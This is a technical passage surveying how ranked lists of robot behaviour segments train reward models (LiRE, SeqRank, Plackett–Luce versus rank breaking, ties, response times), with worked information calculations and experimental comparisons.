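The root scheme also seems easier on annotators. Hwang and colleagues asked human participants to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Separate pairs scored 2.20 on average, the sequential scheme 3.00 and the root scheme 3.93. Participants found it convenient to compare each new clip with their current favourite. LiRE doesn't allow this, because the segment used for comparison changes with every question.

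### What ties do to the ratios

Choi and colleagues measured both ratios on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with Q set to 100. LiRE produced 11.33 pairs and 0.474 segments per answer, with about 9.3 groups per list. SeqRank produced about 2.2 pairs and 1.0 segments per answer, with 2.3 groups per list. Choi and colleagues used the sequential scheme, so these figures don't show how LiRE compares with the stronger root scheme.

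Ties are the main reason that 11.33 pairs per answer is so far above the 2.45 for sixteen segments. Longer lists explain only a small part of the difference. Without ties, 100 answers in the worst case would place 26 segments and give 325 pairs, or 3.25 per answer. In the experiments, 100 answers placed about 47 segments. A tie ends the search early and keeps the number of groups down, which shortens later searches. Ties probably also explain why SeqRank did better than its predicted 1.392, since that calculation excludes them.

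Some of the resulting pairs are ties, which are less useful for telling good behaviour from bad. If 47 segments were spread evenly over nine groups, about 100 of the roughly 1,100 pairs in each list would be ties, and uneven groups would produce more. Choi and colleagues raised the tie threshold from 12.5 to 25, which should increase feedback efficiency further, but LiRE then did only about as well as separate pairs on the button-pressing task.

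### One long list or many short ones?

A low budget Q gives many short lists, which cover more segments, while a high Q gives a few long lists, which contain more pairs. Choi and colleagues tested seven values of Q with 500 answers in all. Q = 1 amounts to separate pairs, since each list ends after one answer. The table gives the trained policy's success rate at pressing a button from above and at pulling a lever.

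| Q | Number of lists | Button-press-topdown | Lever-pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 36.9% | 70.2% |
| 2 | 250 | 59.5% | 69.8% |
| 10 | 50 | 53.6% | 70.5% |
| 20 | 25 | 65.1% | 92.7% |
| 50 | 10 | 71.3% | 93.4% |
| 100 | 5 | 67.2% | 95.7% |
| 500 | 1 | 77.7% | 99.3% |

A single list did best on both tasks. This counts slightly against splitting the budget, which Choi and colleagues introduced to see more segments. A single list also connects all its segments, whereas segments in separate lists aren't ranked against each other. SeqRank, tested with the same linear score function, reached 54.9% and 74.3%, close to the results for Q = 2.

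The differences between neighbouring values of Q mean little, because the results cover only two tasks and vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 19 percentage points. The rise from Q = 1 to Q = 500 is much larger, but part of it may come from longer training. Choi and colleagues trained their reward networks for 300 passes through the pairs, in batches of 512. Each pass therefore has one update with 500 separate pairs, but about 12 with Q = 100, which gives more than 5,600 pairs.

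In another experiment with the exponential score function, raising the number of passes from 300 to 5,000 increased success with separate pairs from 9.6% to 32.9% on the button task and from 50.5% to 75.9% on the lever task. Ranked lists with the same 5,000 passes reached 68.3% and 79.5%. Their advantage on the button task looks real, but on the lever task separate pairs may have done worse mostly because they had too little training.

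### The cost of asking in sequence

In pairwise estimation, a researcher can draw 500 pairs in advance and send them to 500 people. LiRE can't do this, because each question depends on the previous answer. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which may make their method take longer when many annotators could work at once. Different annotators could still build different lists at the same time, which is one practical reason to keep Q moderate.

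Jang and colleagues make interruptions easier to handle by storing each answer in a database and then rerunning the sorting algorithm from the start. The algorithm reads the stored answers until it reaches a pair that nobody has judged, which the program shows to the annotator. The annotator can therefore close the program and continue the next day.

The second limitation is that LiRE can't reuse existing answers about separate pairs. A lab with 1,000 such answers can't turn them into a ranking, since the pairs share no segments, so it would have to collect new ones. Choi and colleagues reply that this may be worth doing. LiRE with 200 new answers did better than 1,000 separate pairs on seven of eight tasks, though it also benefited from the linear score function.

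Both limitations come partly from the choice of sorting algorithm. Choi and colleagues mention merge sort as an alternative, which also needs at most 49 answers for 16 segments. It begins by comparing eight separate pairs, then merges them into lists of four, eight and sixteen. Eight annotators could answer the first eight questions at once, or a lab could take those answers from an existing dataset. With binary insertion, however, a program can add one segment at a time and stop when the budget runs out.

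### Choosing what to rank

LiRE draws its segments at random. An alternative is to ask annotators to rank the items whose ranking would be most informative. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, study this for ready-made lists, such as several answers to the same question, where annotators can rank only some of the lists. They assume that each item's reward is a weighted sum of its known numerical features, and they use the rankings to estimate the unknown weights.

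A ranking provides information about a weight only if the ranked items differ in that feature. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore collect the feature differences between all pairs of items in list i as the columns of a matrix Aᵢ. They then give each list a share πᵢ of the budget, chosen to maximise

log det( Σ πᵢ Aᵢ Aᵢᵀ )

The determinant is large if the chosen lists together vary in every direction of the feature space, and close to zero if some direction is missing. The paper proves that the shares that maximise the determinant also minimise the largest uncertainty about any list. Calculating the shares requires only the features, so a researcher can do it before asking the first question, and annotators can work in parallel.

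Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 questions with five chatbot answers each, using simulated rankings. It needed 150 rankings to order the answers as well as the closest competing method did with 500.

Thekumparampil and colleagues let their algorithm choose any K of N items instead of picking from ready-made lists. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 items from 100, so the algorithm examines at most 100,000 random subsets at each step and shifts some of the budget to the best one. On two search datasets with real rankings, it always ordered the items better than choosing subsets at random did. Results also improved as K grew, but this comparison held the number of rankings constant, and ranking ten items takes an annotator more work than ranking three.

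Neither group tested robot segments, and the assumption of known features fits such segments poorly. A reward network learns its features during training, so they don't exist before the first questions are asked. Maystre and Grossglauser's strategy needs no features. They sort the same items repeatedly, then fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the answers. In their experiments, this performed as well as much more elaborate methods of choosing pairs and used a tiny fraction of the computation.

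Choi and colleagues tried one form of active selection with LiRE. After each list, they trained several reward networks and built the next list from segments on which the networks disagreed. This improved results on the lever task and on a task of sweeping an object into a hole, but worsened them on the button task. Their explanation is that the networks disagree most about segments that are hard to tell apart, so the program may collect too many similar segments.

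## How much more does a ranking tell the estimator than separate pairs?

An annotator who ranks nine segments orders 36 pairs, but the ranking contains much less information than 36 separate comparisons because all 36 results come from the same nine perceived values. Under the Plackett–Luce model, if the segments are equally good, a ranking of nine contains about as much information as twelve separate comparisons.

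### Two error bounds

Zhu and colleagues compare the two ways of fitting a ranking, the full Plackett–Luce likelihood and rank breaking, in a simplified setting. Each item's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the weights are unknown. The data are n independent rankings of K items each. The error is, roughly, how far off the estimated reward difference between two compared items typically is. Leaving out a small regularisation term, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the errors stay below these bounds:

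full likelihood: C · (K² / γ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

rank breaking: C · (1 / γ′) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

C is a constant, and γ and γ′ are small numbers that shrink exponentially as the allowed range of rewards widens. Both bounds halve when the number of rankings quadruples. But neither improves with K. The bound for rank breaking is the same for rankings of two and rankings of nine, and the bound for the full likelihood gets worse by a factor of about 20. (In the squared error the factor K² becomes K⁴, which is how the theorem states it.)

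Zhu and colleagues write that their bound is probably loose in K, and they don't believe its literal implication that longer rankings do harm. The dependence on K comes from two worst-case steps in the proof, each of which multiplies the bound on the squared error by K². One step replaces a matrix of feature differences with the largest value it could have in any direction. The other bounds the random part of the gradient using only the fact that its coefficients for one ranking add up to at most K in absolute value.

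A simple argument also shows that the K⁴ factor can't come from the data. If we keep one randomly chosen pair from each ranking and discard the rest, the remaining pairs are independent and follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the ordinary guarantee for pairs applies, without any K⁴. A ranking of nine can't be less informative than one pair taken from it. Zhu and colleagues treat K as a small constant anyway, and for constant K the factor doesn't affect how fast the error falls with n.

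### What happens with many rankings

Upper bounds only limit how large an estimator's error can be. To see which of the two estimators is better, Zhu and colleagues calculate their *asymptotic variance*, which describes the spread of the estimated weights around the true ones when n is large.

For the full likelihood, the variance is the inverse of the *Fisher information*, a measure of how sharply the data distinguish the true weights from nearby ones. The information in one ranking is a sum over its successive choices:

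I = E[ Σ Covⱼ(φ) ]

Here φ stands for an item's features, and Covⱼ(φ) is the covariance of the features of the item chosen at step j, given the items still available. A choice is informative about a weight if the available items differ in that feature and the outcome is uncertain. With two items this comes down to p(1 − p) times the squared feature difference, where p is the probability that the first one wins. At p = 0.5 the factor is 0.25, and at p = 0.95 it is less than 0.05. (The formula printed in the theorem is twice as large, because it counts each pair of available items twice. The second derivative in the paper's appendix has the correct factor of ½.)

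Rank breaking needs a different formula because its loss treats dependent pairs as independent. The variance is

V = S⁻¹ M S⁻¹

where S is the average curvature of the pairwise loss and M is the variance of its gradient from one ranking to the next. Statisticians call this a sandwich formula, after its shape. If the pairs really were independent, M would equal S and the formula would reduce to S⁻¹, the usual inverse information. In a ranking the pairs tend to err together. If an annotator overrates one segment, that segment wins too many of its comparisons at once, so the gradient varies more than the curvature suggests.

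By a classical theorem, no estimator of this kind has a smaller asymptotic variance than maximum likelihood, so the full likelihood must be more accurate given enough rankings if the Plackett–Luce model is right. Zhu and colleagues checked this in a simulation with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, drawing the features and true weights from normal distributions. Both estimators' errors shrank as the number of rankings grew, but the full likelihood's error was smaller, and the gap was larger at K = 9 than at K = 4.

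Han and Xu found only a slight difference in their own simulations, where each item has a separate reward and no features. They see a practical reason to prefer rank breaking, at least for error bars. Their exact variance formula for the full likelihood runs over every order of the ranked items, which for K = 8 takes 720 times as much computation as the formula for rank breaking. For this reason, they left the full likelihood out of their analysis of horse races with up to 14 runners.

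### A worked case: K equally good segments

Both variance formulas depend on the rewards. The easiest case, K segments with equal rewards, can be worked out by hand. Here the model has a single feature with an unknown weight whose true value is 0, and s² is the variance of that feature among the K segments (dividing by K − 1).

1. An annotator compares two segments drawn at random from the K. Each wins with probability ½, so the information is ¼ times the squared feature difference. That squared difference is 2s² on average, so one comparison gives s²/2.
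2. In a ranking, the annotator chooses the best of m remaining segments. The information is the variance of the feature among these m, this time dividing by m. Since all orders are equally likely, the remaining segments are a random subset, and the average comes to (1 − 1/m)s². Such a choice is therefore worth 2(1 − 1/m) comparisons.
3. Adding this up for m = K, K − 1, and so on down to 2 gives 2(K − H_K) comparisons for the whole ranking, where H_K is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

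For K = 3, the first choice is worth 1.33 comparisons and the second is worth 1, which makes 2.33.

The same approach works for rank breaking, using the sandwich formula.

4. The ranking implies K(K − 1)/2 pairs, each with an average curvature of s²/2, so the total curvature is K(K − 1)s²/4.
5. The gradient is a sum over segments of the feature times the difference between actual and expected rank. When all orders are equally likely, its variance is K(K − 1)(K + 1)s²/12.
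6. The effective information is the squared curvature divided by this variance, or 3K(K − 1)s²/(4(K + 1)). Dividing by s²/2 gives 3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1)) comparisons.

| K | Implied pairs | Worth with full likelihood | Worth with rank breaking | Efficiency kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.25 | 96% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 94% |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 87.5% |
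| 16 | 120 | 25.2 | 21.2 | 84% |
| 64 | 2,016 | 118.5 | 93.0 | 79% |

The number of implied pairs grows with the square of K, but the information grows only in proportion to K and is always equivalent to fewer than two separate comparisons per segment. Rank breaking keeps most of this information. It loses only a few per cent for the short rankings that people can produce at once, and its efficiency falls slowly towards 75% for very long ones. The ratios are the same with several features, because every matrix is a multiple of the same covariance matrix. Han and Xu's general formulas for separate item rewards give the same efficiencies when the rewards are equal.

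A ranking is worth at most two comparisons per segment because it can't contain more information than the perceived values it follows from. If the annotator could write down the perceived value of every segment, errors included, the result would be K noisy numbers. By the same calculation, these would be worth 2(K − 1) comparisons, or 16 for K = 9. A ranking of nine segments is worth 12.3, about three quarters of that.

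Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, used such an all-seeing annotator to prove a lower bound on any estimator's error. They also showed that, with m rankings of K items each, out of N items in all, the total squared error of an unbiased estimator is at least (N − 1)² / (m(K − H_K)). Their setting gives each item a separate reward, but this bound depends on K in the same way as the result derived above.

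Hajek and colleagues also study a more cautious way of splitting a ranking, which keeps only pairs that have no item in common. Nine segments then give four pairs, chosen without looking at the ranks, for instance by matching the first segment to arrive with the fifth, and so on. These pairs are independent, so the ordinary Bradley–Terry theory holds exactly, but the ranking is now worth 4 comparisons, down from 12.3. Using all 36 dependent pairs is better than using four independent ones.

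The dependence among the implied pairs still matters for error bars. Treating the pairs as independent and calculating the variance from the curvature alone makes it too small by a factor of (K + 1)/3. The true variance is 3.3 times the reported one for K = 9 and 5.7 times for K = 16. The estimate itself is fine, but methods that rely on pessimism also use its uncertainty, which they would greatly underestimate.

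The results for equal rewards do not change much when the rewards are 2, 1 and 0. A ranking of three is then worth between 2.3 and 2.8 random comparisons, depending on which reward difference is being estimated. The efficiency of rank breaking, calculated from Han and Xu's formulas, is 99% for the reward of the best segment, 95% for the middle one and 91% for the worst.

### A guarantee that improves with K

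These calculations describe the limit of many rankings and do not cover policies. For a long time, theorems about preference-based learning showed no benefit from longer rankings. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) list the earlier guarantees in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*. The bound from Zhu and colleagues grows as K², and the bounds from Mukherjee and colleagues and from Thekumparampil and colleagues, whose methods choose what to rank, grow as K³.

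Lee and colleagues prove a guarantee that improves as the annotator ranks more answers at once. In their setting, a new question arrives in each of T rounds, and the algorithm picks up to K of N possible answers for an annotator to rank. Rewards are again linear in d known features. After the last round the algorithm outputs a policy, and the error is how much less reward this policy earns on average than the best policy.

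The M-AUPO algorithm chooses the answers whose ranking should reduce uncertainty the most. It starts with the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain, giving less weight to pairs whose outcome is already predictable. It then adds one answer at a time, choosing the one that most increases the uncertainty per answer in the subset, and stops at K answers or when every possible addition would lower this average. Adding answers one by one avoids an infeasible search through all possible subsets.

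If every subset has K answers, the error of M-AUPO is at most of order

d / √(KT)

up to logarithmic factors. Rankings of eight therefore halve the bound compared with pairs. Lee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than order d / (K√T), which leaves a gap of √K between the two results. The lower bound would allow information to grow with the square of K, like the number of implied pairs, while the upper bound has it growing in proportion to K. The equal-reward calculation agrees with the upper bound, which suggests that there is more room to tighten the lower one.

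The upper bound has a second term, of order d²K⁴e^(6B)/T, where B limits the size of the weights. This term shrinks faster than the first as T grows, but K⁴ and the exponential keep it large at first, so the bound is weak for the first few hundred rounds. In a simulation with five features and 100 possible answers, however, larger subsets gave better policies within 200 rounds, for values of K from 2 to 10.

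*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* is a more recent paper on learning rewards from rankings produced by vision-language models, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) counts the result among the theoretical advantages of the Plackett–Luce model. That mixes up the data and the loss. Lee and colleagues prove a bound with the same leading term for rank breaking, and without the K⁴ in the second term, provided that K is not too large compared with d. The improvement comes from having rankings, whichever loss one fits to them. (In their experiments, rank breaking also did somewhat better.)

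Three things limit what the theorem says about offline learning from robot segments:

- M-AUPO learns online. It picks each subset using everything it has learned so far, and the proof depends on that choice. It doesn't cover rankings of randomly drawn segments, which is what LiRE collects, or a dataset that somebody else ranked.
- The annotator ranks single answers with known features, an assumption that fits robot segments poorly.
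- The theorem counts rankings, not effort. A ranking of eight counts as one round, as does a single pair.

For the same total number of items shown to annotators, KT, the leading term of the bound is the same for long rankings and for pairs. Any advantage per item is therefore a constant factor, which such bounds ignore. In the equal-reward calculation, this factor is about 2.7 for nine segments, because showing them in pairs gives 4.5 comparisons, while one ranking of all nine is worth 12.3. Only Hajek and colleagues' independent splitting, which takes four pairs from the ranking, loses this advantage.

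Lee and colleagues rightly claim to be first only within preference-based reinforcement learning. Hajek and colleagues had already proved in 2014 that the error of the full-likelihood estimate falls as 1/√K when each item has its own reward and the subsets are drawn at random.

### When splitting a ranking gives the right rewards

An estimator is *consistent* if it approaches the true rewards as the data grow. Han and Xu prove that rank breaking is consistent for complete rankings from the Plackett–Luce model, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the items. The Bradley–Terry model of the split pairs that is closest to the true distribution of rankings has the true rewards. Equivalently, fitting the pairs makes each item's expected rank match its average observed rank, and the true rewards produce this match.

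This result extends to the case where the number of items N grows with the data, if each item appears in somewhat more than (log N)³ rankings. LiRE falls far short of this condition because each segment normally appears in only one list. Its reward estimates can converge only because the network generalizes across similar segments.

Keeping only neighbouring pairs makes the estimated rewards too close together. Take three segments A, B and C with strengths 4, 2 and 1. A beats C with probability 80%, but A is ahead in only 73% of the rankings where the two are neighbours. This is because B is twice as likely to lie between them when A is ahead as when C is. A reward difference fitted to this pair alone would be 1.01 instead of 1.39.

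Other ways of selecting pairs produce the opposite error. If we keep only the comparison between the first and last segments of each ranking, A wins 89% of its comparisons with C, and the fitted difference is 2.08.

*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) gives the rule, which Hossein Azari Soufiani and colleagues had proved earlier. If a position in the ranking is compared with any lower position, it must be compared with all lower positions, with equal weight. Comparing the winner with everyone else satisfies this rule. A comes first with probability 4/7 and C with probability 1/7, so A wins four out of five of the comparisons between them, which is the correct proportion. Using all the pairs also satisfies the rule. Comparing only neighbours violates it, because the first position is compared with the second but not with the third.

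Partial rankings can bias the estimate even if one uses every pair they reveal. Suppose the annotator only picks the worst of the three segments. Picking C reveals that A and B both beat C. C is worst with probability 0.61, and A with probability 0.10. So A wins 0.85 of the revealed comparisons between A and C, not 0.80, and again more data don't remove the error.

Khetan and Oh solve this by looking for *separators*, items for which the annotator has said exactly which others are better and which are worse. In the partial ranking a, then b, c and d in unknown order, then e, then f, the separators are a and e. The last item, f, doesn't count because nothing is below it. Their estimator compares each separator with everything below it and discards the other pairs, such as b against f. In their simulation, annotators saw 128 of 1,024 items and revealed which items held eight randomly chosen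 ranks. Khetan and Oh's estimator kept improving in proportion to the amount of data. An estimator that used the same number of randomly chosen pairs levelled off, although it could do better when data were scarce because its estimates varied less.

If each annotator reveals only which item is in position p, computing the exact likelihood requires summing over the (p − 1)! possible orders of the items above it. Rank breaking avoids this sum but loses some accuracy. The upper bound on its squared error may be larger than the theoretical minimum by a factor of about p.

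Khetan and Oh also derive a weight for each separator, 1 divided by the number of items below it, so that the winner of a long list, which takes part in many comparisons, doesn't dominate the fit. With these weights, their error guarantee depends on the total number of separators. A complete ranking of K items has K − 1 separators, so here too the information grows in proportion to K.

Ordinary rank breaking loses accuracy mostly because it lacks these weights. When annotators ranked the top items of each set in order, the weighted version did exactly as well as the full likelihood in Khetan and Oh's simulations, and equal weights did worse. Suppose all rewards are equal and each choice among m remaining segments has weight 1/m, which is close to Khetan and Oh's 1/(m − 1). The gradient of the pairwise loss is then exactly half that of the Plackett–Luce loss, so the two estimators have the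 same variance. The 12.5% lost at K = 9 therefore comes from weighting all pairs equally, not from splitting the ranking into pairs.

LiRE's lists don't quite fit any of these theorems because they contain ties. If a tie is read as "order unknown", a list is a partial ranking in which only segments alone in their group are separators. With about 47 segments in nine groups, few segments can be separators. LiRE instead trains on ties as equal rewards, which the consistency proofs don't cover.

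### What the implied pairs of a sorted list add

LiRE deduces most of the pairs in a list from the annotator's answers. For a list of 16 segments, at most 49 answers give all 120 pairs. The deduced pairs add nothing to those answers except the assumption that the annotator's judgements are transitive.

Any reward function that scores A above B and B above C also scores A above C. Adding the preference for A over C to the dataset therefore rules out no reward function that is consistent with the first two preferences.

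The list also contains no more statistical information about the rewards than the answers do, because a fixed procedure turns those answers into the list. Identifying one of the 20.9 trillion possible orders of 16 segments provides about 44 bits of information, and a single two-way answer provides at most one bit. The 120 pairs in the list therefore contain about 44 bits together, not 120, while 49 well-chosen separate pairs could contain 49.

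The equal-reward calculation gives a similar result, but it depends on how annotators err. If each answer has its own error, 49 answers are worth 49 comparisons, whether they form a list or concern separate pairs. If the annotator has one fixed error per segment, as the Plackett–Luce model assumes, every answer about a segment contains the same error. The 49 answers then reveal only the ranking, which is worth 25.2 comparisons. On this measure, 49 separate pairs give the estimator almost twice as much information as the sorted list.

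In Choi and colleagues' experiments, ranked lists usually led to better policies than the same number of separate answers. The calculation seems to contradict this result, but it leaves out several ways sorting could help.

Real segments are not equally good. If two random segments differ by 3 in reward, the better one wins 95% of the time, so comparing them gives less than a fifth of the information that comparing two equally good segments would. Binary search moves from easy comparisons towards segments of similar quality, so its later questions tend to be more informative. This advantage comes from the choice of questions and doesn't depend on anything the program deduces from the answers.

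The calculation also assumes known features, which put all segments on a common scale, so pairs lose nothing by being separate. The worse a reward network generalises from one segment to another, the more it should gain from the connections between segments in a list.

The implied pairs can also help training without adding information. Suppose an annotator compares A with B, B with C, and C with D, and prefers the first each time, as in one of SeqRank's falling runs. Transitivity implies three more pairs. The table shows the derivatives of the pairwise loss when the network initially gives all four equal rewards.

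| Segment | Three answers only | All six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 |
| C | 0 | +0.5 |
| D | +0.5 | +1.5 |

With the three answers alone, the first training step changes the estimated rewards of only the top and bottom segments, because B and C have each won once and lost once. With all six pairs, the first step is larger and already puts the four segments in the right order. Training on the three answers would also reach that order, but more slowly. When the number of passes is fixed, this difference in speed adds to the advantage that ranked lists already get from having more updates per pass. A fair test would train one network on the answers that produced a list and another on all the pairs in it, with the same number of updates.

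## Does a ranking say how much better one segment is than another?

Choi and colleagues explain LiRE's results differently. They argue that separate pairs show only which segment is better, while a ranked list also contains *second-order preference*, information about the relative strength of preferences. In their view, a list ranking segments A, B and C from worst to best implies that C is preferred over A more strongly than over B, and a network trained on all the pairs can learn this.

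The implication is correct, but it adds nothing to the order. In terms of rewards, it is R(C) − R(A) > R(C) − R(B), which simplifies to R(B) > R(A), and we already knew that. It would be more useful to know whether the step from A to B is larger than the step from B to C, but we can't tell from the ranking, because rewards of 0, 1 and 10 give the same ranking as rewards of 0, 9 and 10. Even with a longer list, we can tell that one gap is larger than another only when the first contains the second, as the gap between ranks 2 and 5 contains the gap between ranks 3 and 4.

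The sizes of the gaps between segments can change which policy is best. An offline algorithm adds up step rewards over whole episodes, which are usually much longer than a segment. Suppose one episode contains two segments worth 5 each, and another contains one segment worth 0 and one worth 9. The first episode is better, 10 to 9. If the segment worth 9 were worth 11 instead, the second episode would be better, although the segments would still rank in the same order.

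The lack of information about how much better one outcome is matters more when outcomes depend on chance. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action, which always earns 0, and a risky one, which earns either some positive reward or −10 with equal probability. Any positive reward produces the same order of outcomes (win, safe, lose), but the risky action is better on average only if winning earns more than 10. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a similar result for language models. No algorithm that learns only which of two replies is better can always find the best model, because those comparisons don't establish whether, for example, correcting dangerous medical advice in one reply matters more than improving the style of two others.

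### What an exact order leaves open

An annotator who never makes mistakes gives the same answers under any two sets of rewards that put the segments in the same order. If the rewards are all positive, we could square them or take their logarithms, and the ranking would still fit perfectly.

This freedom shrinks somewhat because a segment's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards. Suppose a robot has three kinds of steps: idle steps worth 0, approach steps worth 1 and pressing steps worth an unknown x. An annotator prefers a segment with three pressing steps to one with ten approach steps, but prefers one with eleven approach steps to the one with three pressing steps. If all the other steps are idle, x must lie between 3.33 and 3.67, so the ranking almost determines how much better one segment is than another, even though the annotator never judged the size of a gap.

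Skalse and colleagues prove how far the order of segments determines the step rewards when an error-free annotator compares all possible segments. In some environments, it determines them up to a positive factor, which is harmless. In others, any increasing transformation of the rewards that keeps zero at zero gives the same order. A real dataset is less favourable than the theorem assumes, since it has only a few hundred answers and may not contain the mixtures needed to determine the rewards.

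### Gaps from inconsistent answers

Oddly, an annotator who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share p of times that A beats B gives the gap directly:

R(A) − R(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

*DOPL* (2024), a method for learning from preferences in resource allocation, uses this formula to express every reward relative to one reference option. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) notes that the choice probabilities for all pairs determine the segment rewards up to an added constant. Under the Plackett–Luce model, rankings reveal differences in reward in the same way.

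*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows that learning indirectly from preferences may add little error in theory. If a known model generates the preferences from the true reward, the error bound for the learned policy has the same leading dependence on the amount of data as when the learner sees a numerical score for each recording.

In practice, large gaps are hard to measure this way. With a gap of 5, the better segment wins 99.3% of the time, so in about half of all batches of 100 answers, every answer favors it. Such a batch shows only that the gap is large. Whitfill and Slocum also object that how consistently people prefer one option doesn't show how much the choice matters. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, but the medical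 mistake matters far more.

Most datasets also have only one answer per pair, so there is no share of answers favoring one segment to calculate. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that a smooth network partly makes up for this by pooling answers about similar items. In their synthetic tests, ordinary Bradley–Terry training recovered some information about the size of the gaps between items.

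Contradictory answers could reveal which segments are close in reward, but LiRE's main experiments contain none because the simulated annotator always follows the true rewards. Even with a human annotator, contradictions can't appear within a list, because binary insertion skips any comparison whose answer already follows from earlier ones.

### Ties

Choi and colleagues' simulated annotator does give some information about gaps, because it answers "equal" unless two segments differ by at least 12.5. Suppose a list has nine groups of one segment each. Binary insertion compares all neighbours directly, so the best segment must be at least 8 × 12.5 = 100 better than the worst, out of a possible 250. Larger groups weaken this bound, because two segments in the same group may differ by more than the threshold.

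But LiRE's loss doesn't use the threshold. It treats a difference of 13 and a difference of 200 as the same kind of win, and it pulls tied segments towards equal rewards, even if they differ by 12.

In Choi and colleagues' tests, smaller thresholds led to better policies, which they attribute to extra second-order preference in the finer answers. A simpler explanation is that finer answers give a finer order. As the threshold approaches zero, ties disappear, and the answers then contain no information about the size of the gaps. If that information were responsible for LiRE's success, very small thresholds should make the policies worse. At a threshold of 25, where LiRE lost its advantage on the button task, segments that differ by up to a tenth of the maximum reward count as ties, and the loss pulls their estimated rewards together.

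People don't have such a sharp threshold. In an experiment in *DAPPER* (2025), a paper on teaching robots skills through preferences, participants called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. That share fell as the behaviours grew more different, and above a certain difference no participant called any pair indistinguishable. When participants chose between similar behaviours, they were right more than 80% of the time. A human tie therefore suggests that the gap is small but doesn't set a firm limit on it.

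### Graded answers and payments

Annotators can also rate the gap directly by saying whether one segment is "slightly" or "significantly" better than another. Yu and colleagues describe two ways to use such labels in the Bradley–Terry loss.

The first is a soft label. Instead of y = 1 for every win, one might use 0.73 for a slight preference and 0.95 for a significant one. The loss for a pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the label, which gives gaps of 1 and about 3. The second is a margin m, subtracted from the difference in rewards:

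P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B) − m)))

With a margin of 2, a reward gap of 3 produces the same loss as a gap of 1 without a margin, so training keeps pushing the two segments' rewards apart. In both cases the annotator supplies only a category, and the researcher decides what number it stands for.

The benefit of graded answers may be small. Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot replies in which annotators marked each preference as clear or slight. Using these labels raised accuracy on a separate test of reward models by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414). Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that people report the strength of their own preferences unreliably.

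Whitfill and Slocum asked for amounts of money instead. Five annotators stated how much they would pay to replace one chatbot reply with another, for more than 25,000 pairs of replies. This took them roughly 6 to 10% longer than simply choosing. Training then fits the difference between two rewards to the stated payment w by minimising

(R(A) − R(B) − w)²

On new pairs, the model trained to predict payments had a 55.92% smaller squared error in predicting them than a Bradley–Terry model trained on choices alone. The payments clearly contained information that the choices lacked, although some improvement was to be expected, since only the first model was trained for this task. No money changed hands, so the amounts may not reflect what people would pay.

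LiRE's three possible answers are cheaper to collect, but they give up this most direct measurement of gaps.

### Response times and agreement

People tend to decide faster when one option is much better. Psychologists describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which evidence accumulates over time until it reaches one of two barriers. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version in which the evidence starts at 0, drifts at a rate equal to the reward gap plus random noise, and stops at +½ or −½. The barrier it reaches determines the answer, and the time it takes to get there is the response time.

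*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that this kind of model reduces exactly to Bradley–Terry if one ignores response times. With barriers at ±½ and time in the model's own units, the standard formulas give the following values.

| Reward gap | Better segment wins | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.231 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.151 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 0.071 |
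| 14 | 99.9999% | 0.036 |

Response times are most useful when choices give the least information about the size of the gap between two segments. When the gap grows from 7 to 14, the share of wins hardly changes, but the mean response time halves. If we count an answer for A as +1 and an answer for B as −1, the gap is the mean answer divided by twice the mean response time.

Timing data are also easy to get. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that even experiments designed for other purposes often have time stamps. In an experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards, adding response times improved predictions. But response times also depend on the person and the difficulty of the task. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) allows each annotator to have a different reward gap and estimates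 the average.

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, also called ResponseRank, makes weaker assumptions. It uses only the order of the response times, and only within a group of comparable answers, such as those from one annotator. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B after 1.2 seconds and C to D after 2.3 seconds. The method assumes that the first gap, g₁ = R(A) − R(B), is larger than the second, g₂ = R(C) − R(D), and that both are above zero. It then fits the Plackett–Luce model to this ranking of gaps:

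P(g₁ ≻ g₂ ≻ 0) = exp(g₁) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1) × exp(g₂) / (exp(g₂) + 1)

The zero at the end ensures that the network also learns which segment won each comparison. With only one comparison, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

LiRE ranks segments, while ResponseRank ranks comparisons. Only a ranking of comparisons can show that the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C, which is the useful sense of second-order preference. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet, which implies that, under reasonable assumptions, such rankings determine the rewards up to an added constant and a positive factor.

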